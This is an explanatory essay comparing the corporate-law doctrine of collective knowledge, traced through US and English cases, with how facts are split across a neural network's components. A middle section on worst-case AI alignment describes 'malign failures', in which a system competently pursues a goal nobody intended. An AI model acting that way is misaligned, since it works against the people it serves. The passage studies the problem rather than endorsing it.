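# Collective Knowledge in Corporate Law and in Neural Networks

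## The question of who knows when facts are split

Collective knowledge is knowledge that people attribute to a group because of what its members separately know. Courts face this issue when a company is tried for an offence that requires it to have known something, and several employees each knew some of the relevant facts but no one knew them all. A similar problem arises for neural networks, the trained programs behind AI systems such as chatbots. A network may take a harmful action even though it contains all the information needed to recognise the harm, if that information is spread across parts that never combine it.

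Suppose a clinic's receptionist takes a new patient's history and learns that he uses drug X. The clinic's pharmacist knows that combining X with drug Y is fatal, but she has never heard of this patient. A nurse who knows neither fact gives him Y, and he dies. All three employees can truthfully testify that they did not know Y would kill him, which raises the question of whether the clinic knew.

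Suppose a doctor pastes the same patient's notes into a language model and asks what to prescribe. One component of the network (a layer, an attention head, or a learned direction in its internal signals) encodes that this patient takes X. Another encodes that taking X with Y is fatal. The model recommends Y. Here too, the system contained both facts, but no single component did. If the developer promised that the system would never knowingly do serious harm, someone has to decide whether this recommendation broke the promise.

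### Where a company's knowledge comes from

A company has no brain, so any knowledge it has must come from people, and a court needs a rule for deciding whose knowledge counts as the company's. For a long time English lawyers avoided the problem by denying that a company could commit a crime. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit treason or felony, although its members could.

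American federal courts now use respondeat superior, the rule that an employee's act and state of mind count as the company's when the employee acts within the scope of employment and at least partly to benefit the company. The U.S. Supreme Court extended this rule from civil to criminal law in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, and federal law forbade rebates. Two of its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents of this so that a Detroit dealer would not ship by water. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and the assistant traffic manager $6,000. The railroad's lawyers objected that the fine fell on innocent shareholders and that the board had authorised no crime. The justices replied that a company profits from its agents' work and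 can act only through them, so courts may charge it with their "knowledge and purposes". They also gave the practical reason that the laws against rebates had failed when prosecutors could charge only individuals.

English courts took a narrower approach. Under the identification doctrine, only the state of mind of those who direct a company counts as the company's own. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the doctrine in Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass (1971). A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packs had run out, and its manager had failed to check. The Lords held that a branch manager, one of several hundred, was not part of the company's directing mind, and Tesco escaped conviction. Parliament has since extended the rule to cover senior managers, starting with economic crimes in 2023.

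Under the identification doctrine, the clinic did not know. Even if a nurse had known everything, her knowledge would not count as the clinic's, because she does not direct it. The result under respondeat superior is less clear. A court can attribute to the clinic both what the receptionist learned at work and what the pharmacist knows. Together, these facts imply that Y would kill this patient, but no employee ever had that thought. A court that attributes it to the clinic is practising aggregation, which means adding together pieces of knowledge that different people hold and attributing the total to the whole. This differs from copying one person's state of mind to the company. The justices in New York Central did not need to consider aggregation, because the traffic managers knew both the published rate and the rebate.

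Connor Elliott points out in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that if courts refuse to aggregate employees' knowledge, managers could keep their company out of court by dividing the work so that no employee sees the whole of a crime.

### The ladder of mental states

This matters more because criminal courts mostly look for scienter, the guilty state of mind that a statute requires, rather than punishing outcomes alone. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four such states in descending order of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these and requires no proof of a state of mind. The definitions of the four in this table follow the summaries of *Borden* in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* and on SCOTUSblog. The nurses in the table are invented.

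| Rung | What it takes | A nurse who dispenses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consciously desiring the result | Wants the patient dead |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain, wanted or not | Has seen both facts, but the queue is long |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards | Sees a warning flag on the chart and does not open it |
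| Negligence | Being unaware of such a risk when one should have been aware | Never looks at the chart, though any competent nurse would |
| Strict liability | Only the act itself | Gives Y to a patient on X, for whatever reason |

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on, requires purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence for almost every offence and reserves strict liability for minor ones. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, requires one of these four mental states for a conviction for murder, any other felony or a misdemeanour, but none for a "violation".

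The rung also affects the punishment. Borden concerned a federal law that imposes a minimum of 15 years in prison on a person who has three violent felony convictions and later possesses a gun. Willamette Law Online's *Borden v. United States* (2021) reports that only violence above the rung of recklessness counts towards the three. According to The ALI Adviser, Justice Kagan reasoned that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk, which is less blameworthy than deliberately choosing to harm. The line is contestable, since Kagan wrote for four justices, a fifth agreed only with the outcome, and four dissented.

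Almost anyone would call the clinic negligent, since a competent clinic checks a new drug against the patient's other drugs before dispensing it. Recklessness would require someone to have noticed a risk, and nobody had. Aggregation would therefore raise the clinic's culpability two levels, from negligence to knowledge. Lawyers fight over aggregation mainly for this reason.

One advantage of negligence is that a court can judge it from outside. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes holding AI systems to what a reasonable person would have done, partly because "intent" is hard to define in terms of a network's internal numbers. She cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline to information its chatbot had made up and says it did not matter whether the information was true or whether the chatbot was "joking". This seems a sensible way to decide who pays, but it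 does not distinguish a system that blundered from one that had all the information it needed to foresee the harm. Making that distinction requires examining the system's internals.

### How a transformer holds information

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer holds information in its weights, which are numbers set during training and the same for every user, and in its activations, which are numbers it computes anew from the text it is given. In the clinic example, the fact that X with Y is fatal came from pharmacology texts in the training data, so it is in the weights. The fact that this patient takes X came from the notes, so it is only in the activations, and only while the model is processing those notes. This difference is much like the one between the pharmacist's education and the receptionist's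 form.

For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, which researchers call the residual stream. The layers run in a fixed order. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. If x is the stream at one token before a layer, then in the usual design the stream after it is

x′ = x + a + m

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the mention of X in the notes can affect a recommendation hundreds of words later. The feed-forward block works on one token's stream at a time, and a good deal of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in the weights of these blocks.

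Each layer adds to the stream, so what an early layer writes there stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. The clinic had no equivalent, which would have been a board that every employee walked past, with the receptionist's form hung on it. But a later layer responds only to patterns in the stream that its weights pick out, so the fact about X can stay in the stream through the last layer without affecting the output.

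A network usually has no single unit that becomes active for "takes drug X" and for nothing else. One unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, and a feature (a property that the network represents) usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many units. A stream of n numbers can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has units, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

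"Component" is harder to define than "employee". The receptionist and the pharmacist are separate people, but a researcher picks out the direction that encodes "takes X" from a space in which the sum of two directions is also a direction. The claim that no single component holds both facts therefore depends partly on what counts as a component.

### Why limit a guarantee to knowing harm

Developers mostly train and test AI systems for average performance, which is a poor guide to very bad failures. A medical model might recommend a fatal drug combination once in ten million consultations. A test of a million consultations would miss the fault about nine times in ten, but a service handling a hundred million consultations a year would make the recommendation about ten times a year. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses this kind of risk as P(C(M(x))),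 the probability that the model M, given an input x from some process that generates test cases, produces an output in the class C of catastrophes. Testers can search for a long time without finding such an input even when that probability is above zero. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than any low estimate of the probability, because it establishes that the system will not fail in a specified way on any input.

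No system could offer that for every kind of mistake. If the patient hides that he takes X, a clinic or a network can save him only by never giving Y to anyone.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), built this limit into his definitions in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once. In his model, an agent acts over a series of episodes, and each leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge, who may at first be a human reviewer, can mark a transcript as catastrophic, and the agent fails if it produces even one such transcript in real use. But the judge should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones, which people had a right to expect it to handle. A reader explained in a comment under the post why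 some such condition is necessary. If the judge looked only at outcomes and the environment could do anything, some environments would end in disaster whatever the agent did, so no agent could pass. The reader suspected that the test would come down to whether the actions were "knowably going to cause something bad".

Christiano later narrowed the target to malign failures, in which a system behaves competently but in the service of a goal nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it meets a novel situation and does not know how to handle it. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about malign ones because they require competence, which a network acquires only through what it does in training. The machinery that produces a malign failure should therefore also run during training, under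 other conditions, where researchers have some chance of finding it. He admitted that the line between the two can blur. If a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies its guess, a small error becomes competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A commenter on the post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes the aim more simply, as a robot that does not deliberately murder its owner, and adds that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible.

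Christiano's two tests are closer to negligence and purpose than to knowledge. The 2016 test concerns what an agent should have been able to handle, which is close to a question about negligence. The later test concerns whether the agent pursued an unintended goal, which is closer to purpose. A guarantee against knowing harm falls between them, and it is appealing because it only requires the system to act on information it already has. The two tests classify the split network's recommendation differently. The network's notes mentioned X and its training had covered the interaction, so a judge could fairly have expected it to cope, and by the 2016 test the recommendation was a catastrophe. But the network pursued no hidden goal, so by the later test the same recommendation was a benign failure, outside that test's guarantee. Whether it was knowing harm depends on what it takes for the network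 to know.

Lawyers have three main answers for companies, and each can be turned into a formal condition on a network. The collective knowledge doctrine, which the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) made famous, holds that a company knows the sum of what its employees know within the scope of their work, so the clinic knew. Opponents of the doctrine say the clinic did not know, because a court can attribute guilty knowledge to a company only if one person had all of it. Others would first ask how the clinic handled information, especially whether it had a working route by which the receptionist's note should have reached the pharmacist.

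## The view that a company knows the sum of what its employees know

The collective knowledge doctrine took shape in prosecutions of American trucking companies over their paperwork. Federal rules limited how long a driver could drive without rest, and inspectors enforced the limits by reading logs in which each driver recorded when he drove, worked and slept. Employers had to make their drivers keep these logs, and an employer that "knowingly and willfully" kept a false one committed a crime.

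### Logs, citations and sick drivers

Inland Freight Lines ran trucks between Salt Lake City and Oakland. One driver's log for a day in October 1948 showed him driving until 1:30 p.m. and then resting in his sleeping berth, but prosecutors alleged that he had spent six hours of that day on other work. That charge never went to the jury, but the jury convicted the company on five similar ones. The company's offices held reports that contradicted the logs. One employee knew what was in the logs, another knew what was in the reports, and nobody knew both. In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed both employees' knowledge to the company. The judges cited New York Central, although that case had not involved combining different employees' knowledge. The company won the appeal and the case went back for a second trial, but later courts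 kept quoting the passage about the employees' combined knowledge.

The facts were clearer in *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc* (D. Minn. 1971). Sawyer used about 300 drivers a day and received some 9,000 logs a month. In eight instances, the log listed the driver as off duty or somewhere else when an officer was citing him, usually for an overweight load. Different employees handled the logs and the citations, and the logs could be seen to be false only when compared with the citations. Company officials had told a government inspector that policing the logs would cost too much, but the judge was not persuaded. Catching these eight would probably have cost little, since a clerk needed only to pull one log for each citation instead of checking all 9,000. The company was fined $1,600 and lost its appeal in *United States v. Sawyer Transport Inc*.

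Courts also cite the Eighth Circuit's *Riss & Company v. United States* (1958) for the doctrine, but the case supports it less than it seems to. Riss's drivers could drive no more than ten hours in any twenty-four unless they then rested for eight. Several drove for 12 to 15½ hours and honestly logged it. The log clerk in St. Louis, Jane Rulon, was supposed to send headquarters in Kansas City a daily form listing such violations, but she left these out. The logs followed some weeks later. A clerk in Kansas City checked that the drivers had filled them in correctly, but never compared them with Rulon's forms. Every employee responsible for the logs denied noticing the violations before the government brought charges.

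Riss had a good safety programme on paper, with patrol cars that stopped its drivers on the road and a week's training at the University of Kansas for the 18 best drivers. But the trial judge convicted it on 14 counts and fined it $3,350. The appeal judges agreed, because "the means were present" to detect the violations and Riss had missed so many in four months that it must have been indifferent to its duty. However, each violation was visible at a glance on a single log, so the case is about a company that did not look at its records, rather than one that did not combine them.

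The 1974 prosecution of the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C. depended on adding together what different employees knew. Too many drivers were calling in sick at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia, so in 1972 the company began sending a letter recording an unexcused absence to anyone who did. A doctor's note would cancel the letter, but the company spread this only by word of mouth, and two drivers' families said nobody had told them. In September Loring Nail asked for the night off because of an injured back, heard about the letter, and went to work after all. In October Carlton Brown did the same with an ear infection. He drove 110 miles, vomited, and ended up in an emergency room.

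The judge acquitted the company over Nail but convicted it over Brown and fined it $100. The difference was that by the time of Brown's trip, the drivers' union had filed a formal grievance about the letters, so people at the company knew that the letters worried drivers. The judge combined this with what the dispatcher had heard about Brown's ear, and concluded that the company knew Brown was unfit to drive even though he had asked for his run back. No employee is on record as having drawn that conclusion. Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, explain that the judge then treated the company's failure to act on its collective knowledge as wilful. This was a small step under the trucking statutes. When an act is wrong only because a statute forbids it, courts often require no evil purpose, and plain indifference to the statute is enough.

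### Why add the pieces together

If a haulier worked alone and filed both the log and the citation himself, he would know that the log was false, and a court would convict him. Sawyer received the same two papers. If courts considered only what each clerk knew, Sawyer would escape conviction because it was large enough to employ two clerks.

Courts already treat the combined acts of employees as the company's act. If one employee books a delivery, another loads the truck and a third drives it, the company has made the delivery. It would be odd to attribute the combined work to the company but not the combined knowledge.

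Adding up what employees know also puts pressure on the people who can prevent violations. Sawyer's log clerk and her colleague who handled citations had no reason to ask about each other's records, and only their managers could arrange for the two to be compared. When the Eighth Circuit upheld Riss's conviction, it quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's reason for holding businesses responsible for what their agents do, which is that it makes the owners ensure those agents obey the law.

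The judges in these cases added up far less than everything the company's employees knew. They counted records that the law required the company to keep, notices that it had received and answered, and a complaint from its own union.

### What Bank of New England decided

The trucking fines were modest, but the felonies in the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) carried fines of up to $500,000 each. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch, made 31 withdrawals above that amount between May 1983 and July 1984. For every withdrawal, he made out two to four cheques to cash, each for less than $10,000, and handed them together to one teller, who gave him the total in a lump sum. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

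The teller who paid McDonough saw every cheque and all the cash. A common retelling wrongly says that he went to several tellers and that each saw only one part of the withdrawal, which makes the case look like the clinic. The confusion may come from an earlier case that the judges discuss, in which a customer bought three cheques for $8,500 each from three tellers at two branches.

Knowledge of the law might have been split among employees at the Bank of New England. The bank argued that the rules did not clearly cover several small cheques that added up to one large withdrawal, so prosecutors had to show that the bank knew the rules covered them. The trial judge told jurors that they could find the bank knew this if one employee knew that such withdrawals had to be reported. They could also find it if employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B a second and C a third, because the bank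 then knew all three.

The bank's lawyers objected that jurors could use this instruction to convict it for negligently running a "poor communications network". They argued that a company does not know something if one part of it has half the information and another part has the other half. The appeal judges replied that companies divide their duties and operations into small components, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the aggregate of those components. They called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because the bank was compartmentalised, as all large companies are.

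That is a good reply to a company that wants to benefit from its own divisions, but it does not answer the point about negligence. A company can fail to connect two facts through incompetence alone, and the sum of what its employees know is the same whether the failure was innocent or not.

Collective knowledge could establish one element of the crime, but it was not enough to convict an incompetent bank, because the statute punished only wilful failures to report. Prosecutors also had to prove a specific intent to break the law. The trial judge again gave the jurors two options. They could find that some employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank as an institution had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To judge the second, they were to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they complied, and responded to the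 information it received. The instructions as a whole ruled out conviction for accidents or mistakes.

The prosecutors probably did not need it even for that element. If Simona Wong, a former teller, was telling the truth, one person at the bank knew both about the withdrawals and that they had to be reported. Wong testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because the head teller, Patricia Murphy, had told her so, and that Murphy had once deliberately chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo to all head tellers and branch managers, the branch manual and the instructions on the back of the reporting form all dealt with adding a customer's transactions together. Employees thought McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of trying to avoid the reports.

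The jury nevertheless acquitted Murphy and the other head teller, Carol Orlandella, of aiding and abetting the failures to report. It also acquitted McDonough, but convicted the bank on all 31 counts. The jurors may have found the bank guilty by combining what innocent employees knew. But an acquittal means only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt about that defendant on that charge, and other employees had also handled the withdrawals. The opinion does not record which of the judge's options the jurors chose.

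Lawyers have since argued about what the conviction rests on. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the appeal judges seem to have relied on Murphy's own wilfulness, and so on ordinary respondeat superior. They work for a law firm that defends companies, and their reading is about half right. The judges cited the evidence about Murphy, but they also wrote that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure at least to inquire whether the withdrawals were reportable, which does not depend on Murphy. The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, later cited the case as authority that wilfulness depends on the intent of specific employees. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction on organisational indifference that the First Circuit had expressly approved.

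### Why intent is harder to add up

Nyquist and colleagues use an example, loosely based on a real case, to distinguish collective knowledge from collective intent. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knew that it had made the statement and knew the facts that made it false. But neither employee lied, so to convict the company of wilfully making a false statement, a court would have to attribute to it an intention that no employee had.

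Crudo and Schalkwyk describe sufficient knowledge as a question of quantity and sufficient intent as a question of quality. One explanation is that two facts can together imply a third. "We certified that there was no conflict" and "there is a conflict" imply that the certificate is false, even if nobody has put them together. Aims do not combine this way. If A wants to finish the form and B wants to keep the contractor happy, their combined aims are to do both, and these do not include deceiving the agency.

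A federal judge in Pennsylvania declined to extend this view to intent in *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990). A jury had convicted the bank of conspiring to defraud the United States. The judge accepted in a footnote that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees, but wrote that specific intent "cannot be similarly aggregated". The jury therefore needed evidence that at least one agent of the bank had meant to join the conspiracy. The judge cited *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* in support, which is a little strange, since the judge in that case had found the trucking company wilful without identifying any employee who was.

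Prosecutors tested the limits of collective knowledge again after a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, in 2010. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges of obstructing the accident investigators and violating the Pipeline Safety Act in *PG&E Charged With Obstruction Of The Investigation*. Prosecutors had told the grand jury, the citizens who decide whether to bring charges, that PG&E could break the law wilfully through the actions of all its employees, even if no single employee acted wilfully. PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges for that reason. Courthouse News reported that PG&E's lawyer Steven Baur argued at a hearing that using collective knowledge to show wilfulness was prejudicial.

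The judge refused to dismiss the indictment in 2015. He reasoned that PG&E had an affirmative legal duty to follow the safety rules, and that if its employees knew of the duty and disregarded it, the company could be said to have disregarded it wilfully. He also noted that the prosecutors had not asked anyone to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". His reasoning is therefore fairly narrow, because employees who know of a duty and disregard it are not innocent. The test was also lenient towards the prosecutors, since a judge can dismiss an indictment for errors before a grand jury only if the errors prejudiced the defendant.

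At trial in 2016, the judge instead told the jurors that they could find PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The jury convicted the company that August. Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) attributed the verdict to the collective knowledge doctrine, and at least one other commentator called the case the first in decades to convict a company on a theory of collective intent. The trial instruction is strong evidence against both descriptions. Crudo and Schalkwyk also say that PG&E lost the argument about intent, which is true only of the pretrial stage.

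FedEx made a similar objection in the same federal court in 2016. Prosecutors had accused it of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, an ordinary crime of agreement rather than a paperwork offence. The judge refused to dismiss the charges and wrote that FedEx had cited no controlling authority against instructions on collective knowledge or collective intent. Crudo and Schalkwyk treat this as the first time a court applied collective intent outside regulatory offences. But the judge also found that FedEx had not shown that the grand jury received any such instruction, and Nyquist and colleagues point out that the prosecutors seem to have read their instructions as covering only knowledge. The case ended before the judge had to choose an instruction for trial, so it settles little.

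In criminal cases, American courts mostly let prosecutors add up what employees know, but don't let them treat the total as proof of a guilty purpose. The main exception is the line of trucking cases that the PG&E judge followed in 2015. Nyquist and colleagues identify three features of those cases that most federal prosecutions of companies lack: the company had a specific duty to act, the courts read "willfully" to include indifference, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard rather than an honest mistake. The Justice Department also seems to be losing interest in the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In December he and the deputy attorney general said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also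 charge an individual.

### Halabi's argument from how firms lose information

Adding up employees' knowledge has more effect under statutes that do not also require specific intent, such as the False Claims Act. The Act makes companies liable for knowingly or recklessly false claims on federal money, and they may have to pay three times the government's loss. Once a court finds that a company knew its claim was false, the company cannot escape liability by showing that it had no bad purpose.

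Halabi (2016), in *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*, argues that courts should aggregate employees' knowledge under this Act. He quotes a trial judge who told the jury, in a fraud case against a company with tens of thousands of employees, to treat what the employees knew as if someone had combined it into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jurors could find that the company had that picture and had acted knowingly. In *Science Applications* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge as proof of scienter under the Act, but Halabi wants other courts to accept it.

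His case rests on how information moves inside companies. Bad news travels up more slowly than good news and changes on the way. An employee who fears for his job does best to hide a problem, and a manager who has committed to a plan tends to explain away evidence against it. This can happen without any conspiracy. Companies choose structures that save money and help them exploit opportunities, and inconvenient facts tend to get lost in those same structures. A rule that excuses a company whenever no individual had all the facts would therefore excuse it for using the most profitable structures.

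The Ford Pinto is his main example. At least 27 people died between 1973 and 1980 because the car's petrol tank could rupture and catch fire in common collisions. Ford's Lee Iacocca had ruled that the car should weigh under 2,000 pounds and sell for around $2,000. The manager in charge answered every design question with these two figures, so his subordinates stopped asking him and decided for themselves. The official who handled recalls had inherited about 100 active campaigns, and the Pinto's fires did not seem urgent to him. Ford had also commissioned a report to oppose new fuel-leak standards, and it priced each victim of such a collision at $200,000. Asking which of these people knew that the car was dangerous may miss what went wrong, because the manager's way of answering questions kept concerns about safety from reaching him.

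When a company has tens of thousands of employees, an investigator with hindsight can pick out the few facts that fit together and ignore the millions that did not seem to matter at the time. The Minnesota judge in Sawyer could name the two papers that a clerk should have compared, but it is much harder to say which two papers at Ford somebody should have compared, and when.

Halabi proposes shifting the burden of proof to the company, which could defend itself by showing mere negligence or mistake. This answers the Bank of New England's complaint about its communications network better than the appeal judges did, because a company that had only been careless could avoid liability. The company would have to prove its own carelessness, which seems fair when it holds the records and wrote the procedures. In the clinic example, a court would presume from the receptionist's form and the pharmacist's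 training that the clinic knew Y would kill the patient. The clinic would then have to show that the form didn't reach the pharmacist because of nothing worse than a mistake.

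## The view that some one person must know

Opponents of the collective knowledge doctrine think the clinic knew only if one person there knew, so they would not require it to prove anything. In their view, the receptionist and the pharmacist were each innocent, and having the same employer does not make them jointly guilty.

### Why innocent pieces may not add up

English judges met a simple version of the problem in Armstrong v Strain in the early 1950s. The owner of a bungalow knew that it had suffered from subsidence. His estate agent did not know this and told a buyer that the bungalow was in good condition. The buyer later sued for fraud. But the agent had believed what he said, and the owner had not known that the agent was saying it. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, held that adding one innocent state of mind to another does not produce a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed.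 The result would have been different if the owner had kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead people.

This is uncomfortable for the same reason as the trucking cases. If the owner had shown the buyer round himself and used the same words, he would have committed fraud. Parliament later helped such buyers without disturbing Devlin's reasoning. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a buyer who relied on a false statement can claim damages without proving that anyone was dishonest, unless the seller proves that he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

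Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, explains why adding up the facts that employees know doesn't give a company the conclusions that follow from them. Suppose a man withdraws $5,500 in cash at each of two branches of a bank. Each teller knows about the withdrawal at that branch, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. None of them knows that the same man made both withdrawals. If a court adds together what the three employees know, the bank knows about the two withdrawals and the reporting rule. For the bank to know that it had to file a report, somebody would also have had to notice that the customer was the same man, add the sums, and compare the total with the limit.

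Courts that apply the collective knowledge doctrine treat a company as knowing both the separate facts its employees know and the conclusion that follows from them. But infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of facts, and nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. Judges therefore have to choose which conclusions to attribute to the company, and Diamantis warns that they may not notice they are choosing. He quotes a federal judge who feared in 1992 that a company would be paralysed if courts credited it with everything known to every employee, even the newest recruit.

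In the clinic, anyone who saw both facts would easily have drawn the missing conclusion. Opponents of aggregation can accept this. If a conclusion was easy and important, the clinic deserves blame for failing to draw it, but the law usually calls that failure negligence rather than knowledge.

Mukasey (1988), in *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp*, had to decide whether a company could be in doubt when none of its employees was. Standard & Poor's had published a description of some Pan American Airways bonds that holders could convert into shares. First Equity, a Florida broker, took it to mean that holders who converted at certain times would also receive interest, and its clients lost money. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that the publisher knew the description was false or had serious doubts about it. They pointed out that the publisher's employees disagreed about what the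 description meant. Two had allegedly told First Equity by telephone that Pan Am would pay the interest, while others testified that they had understood the opposite. The plaintiffs argued that the company therefore had no settled understanding of its own text and had published it recklessly.

Mukasey, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed the claim. He accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but wrote that it can have a culpable state of mind only when a single individual has that state of mind. His ruling seems right on the facts. Two people who confidently disagree differ from one person in doubt, because neither has noticed a reason to check.

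His supporting example, *Kern Oil* (1986), goes further than he admitted. A buyer had paid more for oil than its contract allowed. Its accounting department knew the price, and its legal department knew the contract's limit. The seller argued that the buyer had overpaid knowingly and voluntarily, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Nobody had accused the buyer of wrongdoing, so the court was refusing to combine employees' knowledge even when guilt was not at issue. The buyer was also the party that had lost money. If courts always combined what employees know, they would sometimes harm a company that had made an honest mistake.

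### How aggregation can punish carelessness as knowledge

The Bank of New England's lawyers had complained that jurors could convict the bank for poor communications. Tatel (2010), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, developed that complaint into a full argument.

In 1992 Science Applications agreed to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material from nuclear sites. The company promised to avoid work that might bias its advice and to disclose any conflict of interest at once. It certified that it had none, and did so again each time the contract changed and in a follow-on contract in 1999. But it was also working for British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs, which had contracts to clean up government buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and material from the site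 was to be recycled. One of Science Applications' vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. In October 1999 a member of the public raised the matter at an open meeting, and the commission stopped the company's work.

The government sued under the False Claims Act. The trial judge gave the jury an instruction, which Halabi quotes with approval, about a collective pool of information. The jury found that the company had knowingly submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements. The judge tripled the damages of nearly $2 million and added penalties, for a total of about $6.5 million. The jury also awarded $78 for breach of contract, which required no proof of knowledge.

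Tatel and his two colleagues threw out the larger award. The Act defines knowing conduct as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. When Congress adopted this definition in 1986, it wanted to catch executives who deliberately avoided learning the truth, but not to punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. Tatel objected that the pool instruction imposed liability for "a type of loose constructive knowledge", meaning knowledge the law attributes to someone who does not have it.

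He said the jurors could have found against the company even if they believed that nobody there was aware, or even recklessly unaware, of both the commission's contract and the conflicting work. They could have done so even if they also believed that the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. This last point makes the objection stronger than the bank's version, because a company that took reasonable steps was not even negligent. Suppose the clinic had a good system for checking prescriptions, and it failed once through nobody's fault. The employees' combined knowledge would be the same as before, so aggregation would take the clinic from the bottom of the ladder of mental states almost to the top.

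The government cited *Bank of New England* and warned that companies could divide up information to escape the law. Tatel replied that the Act already covered this, since a plaintiff could try to show that a company's structure had kept it deliberately or recklessly ignorant. His reply depends on the Act's wording. Where a criminal statute punishes only actual knowledge, prosecutors cannot rely on recklessness, so refusing to aggregate leaves a larger gap in liability.

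The government also argued that the instruction had made no difference, because some employees knew about both the company's duties to the commission and its other work. Tatel agreed that a jury could have found the company liable through them. But the company maintained that it had reasonably seen no conflict, because the Department of Energy, not the commission, oversaw the work at Oak Ridge. If the jurors believed that these employees, the best informed in the company, honestly saw no conflict either, they could still have pooled what different employees knew and found that the company knew of one.

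The trial judge had also told the jurors that negligence was not enough, but Tatel thought the pool instruction allowed them to find the company liable for negligence anyway. The appeals judges ordered a new trial on the False Claims Act counts and left the breach of contract finding in place.

Tatel drew on the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), which also concerned a government contractor and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The judges disapproved of proving scienter from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who might never have dealt with each other, but they also refused to adopt a "single actor" rule. Nyquist and colleagues report that the judges feared companies would respond to such a rule by setting up separate offices that only signed certificates.

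The person who knows and the person who signs can therefore be different people. The trial judge in Science Applications had said much the same, and Tatel did not criticise that part of the instructions. In Tatel's version, it is enough that some employee knew both that the company was breaking its contract and that the duty it was breaking mattered to the government's decision to pay. This makes the one-person view harder to exploit than its critics suggest. A company cannot protect itself by having an uninformed employee sign the form if a colleague knows that the company is breaking its contract.

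### Whose mind counts in securities fraud

Courts have divided over the same issue in securities fraud cases, where investors sue a company over a false public statement. Since 1995 the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has required investors to set out facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Crow (2010), in *Riding the Fence on Collective Scienter*, reports that judges dismissed about 20% of securities fraud claims before the Act and almost 44% after it. Outsiders can rarely say which employee knew what, so some investors' lawyers tried combining one person's false statement with another person's guilty knowledge.

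Crow imagines a company whose new drug has a terrible side effect. In her first version, the chief executive praises the drug in good faith, while scientists in a small foreign laboratory know about the side effect and decide to tell nobody. In another, the finance chief has heard about it and asks his staff to keep quiet. In the last, the chief executive knows but makes no statement himself, and he lets the public relations department issue false ones.

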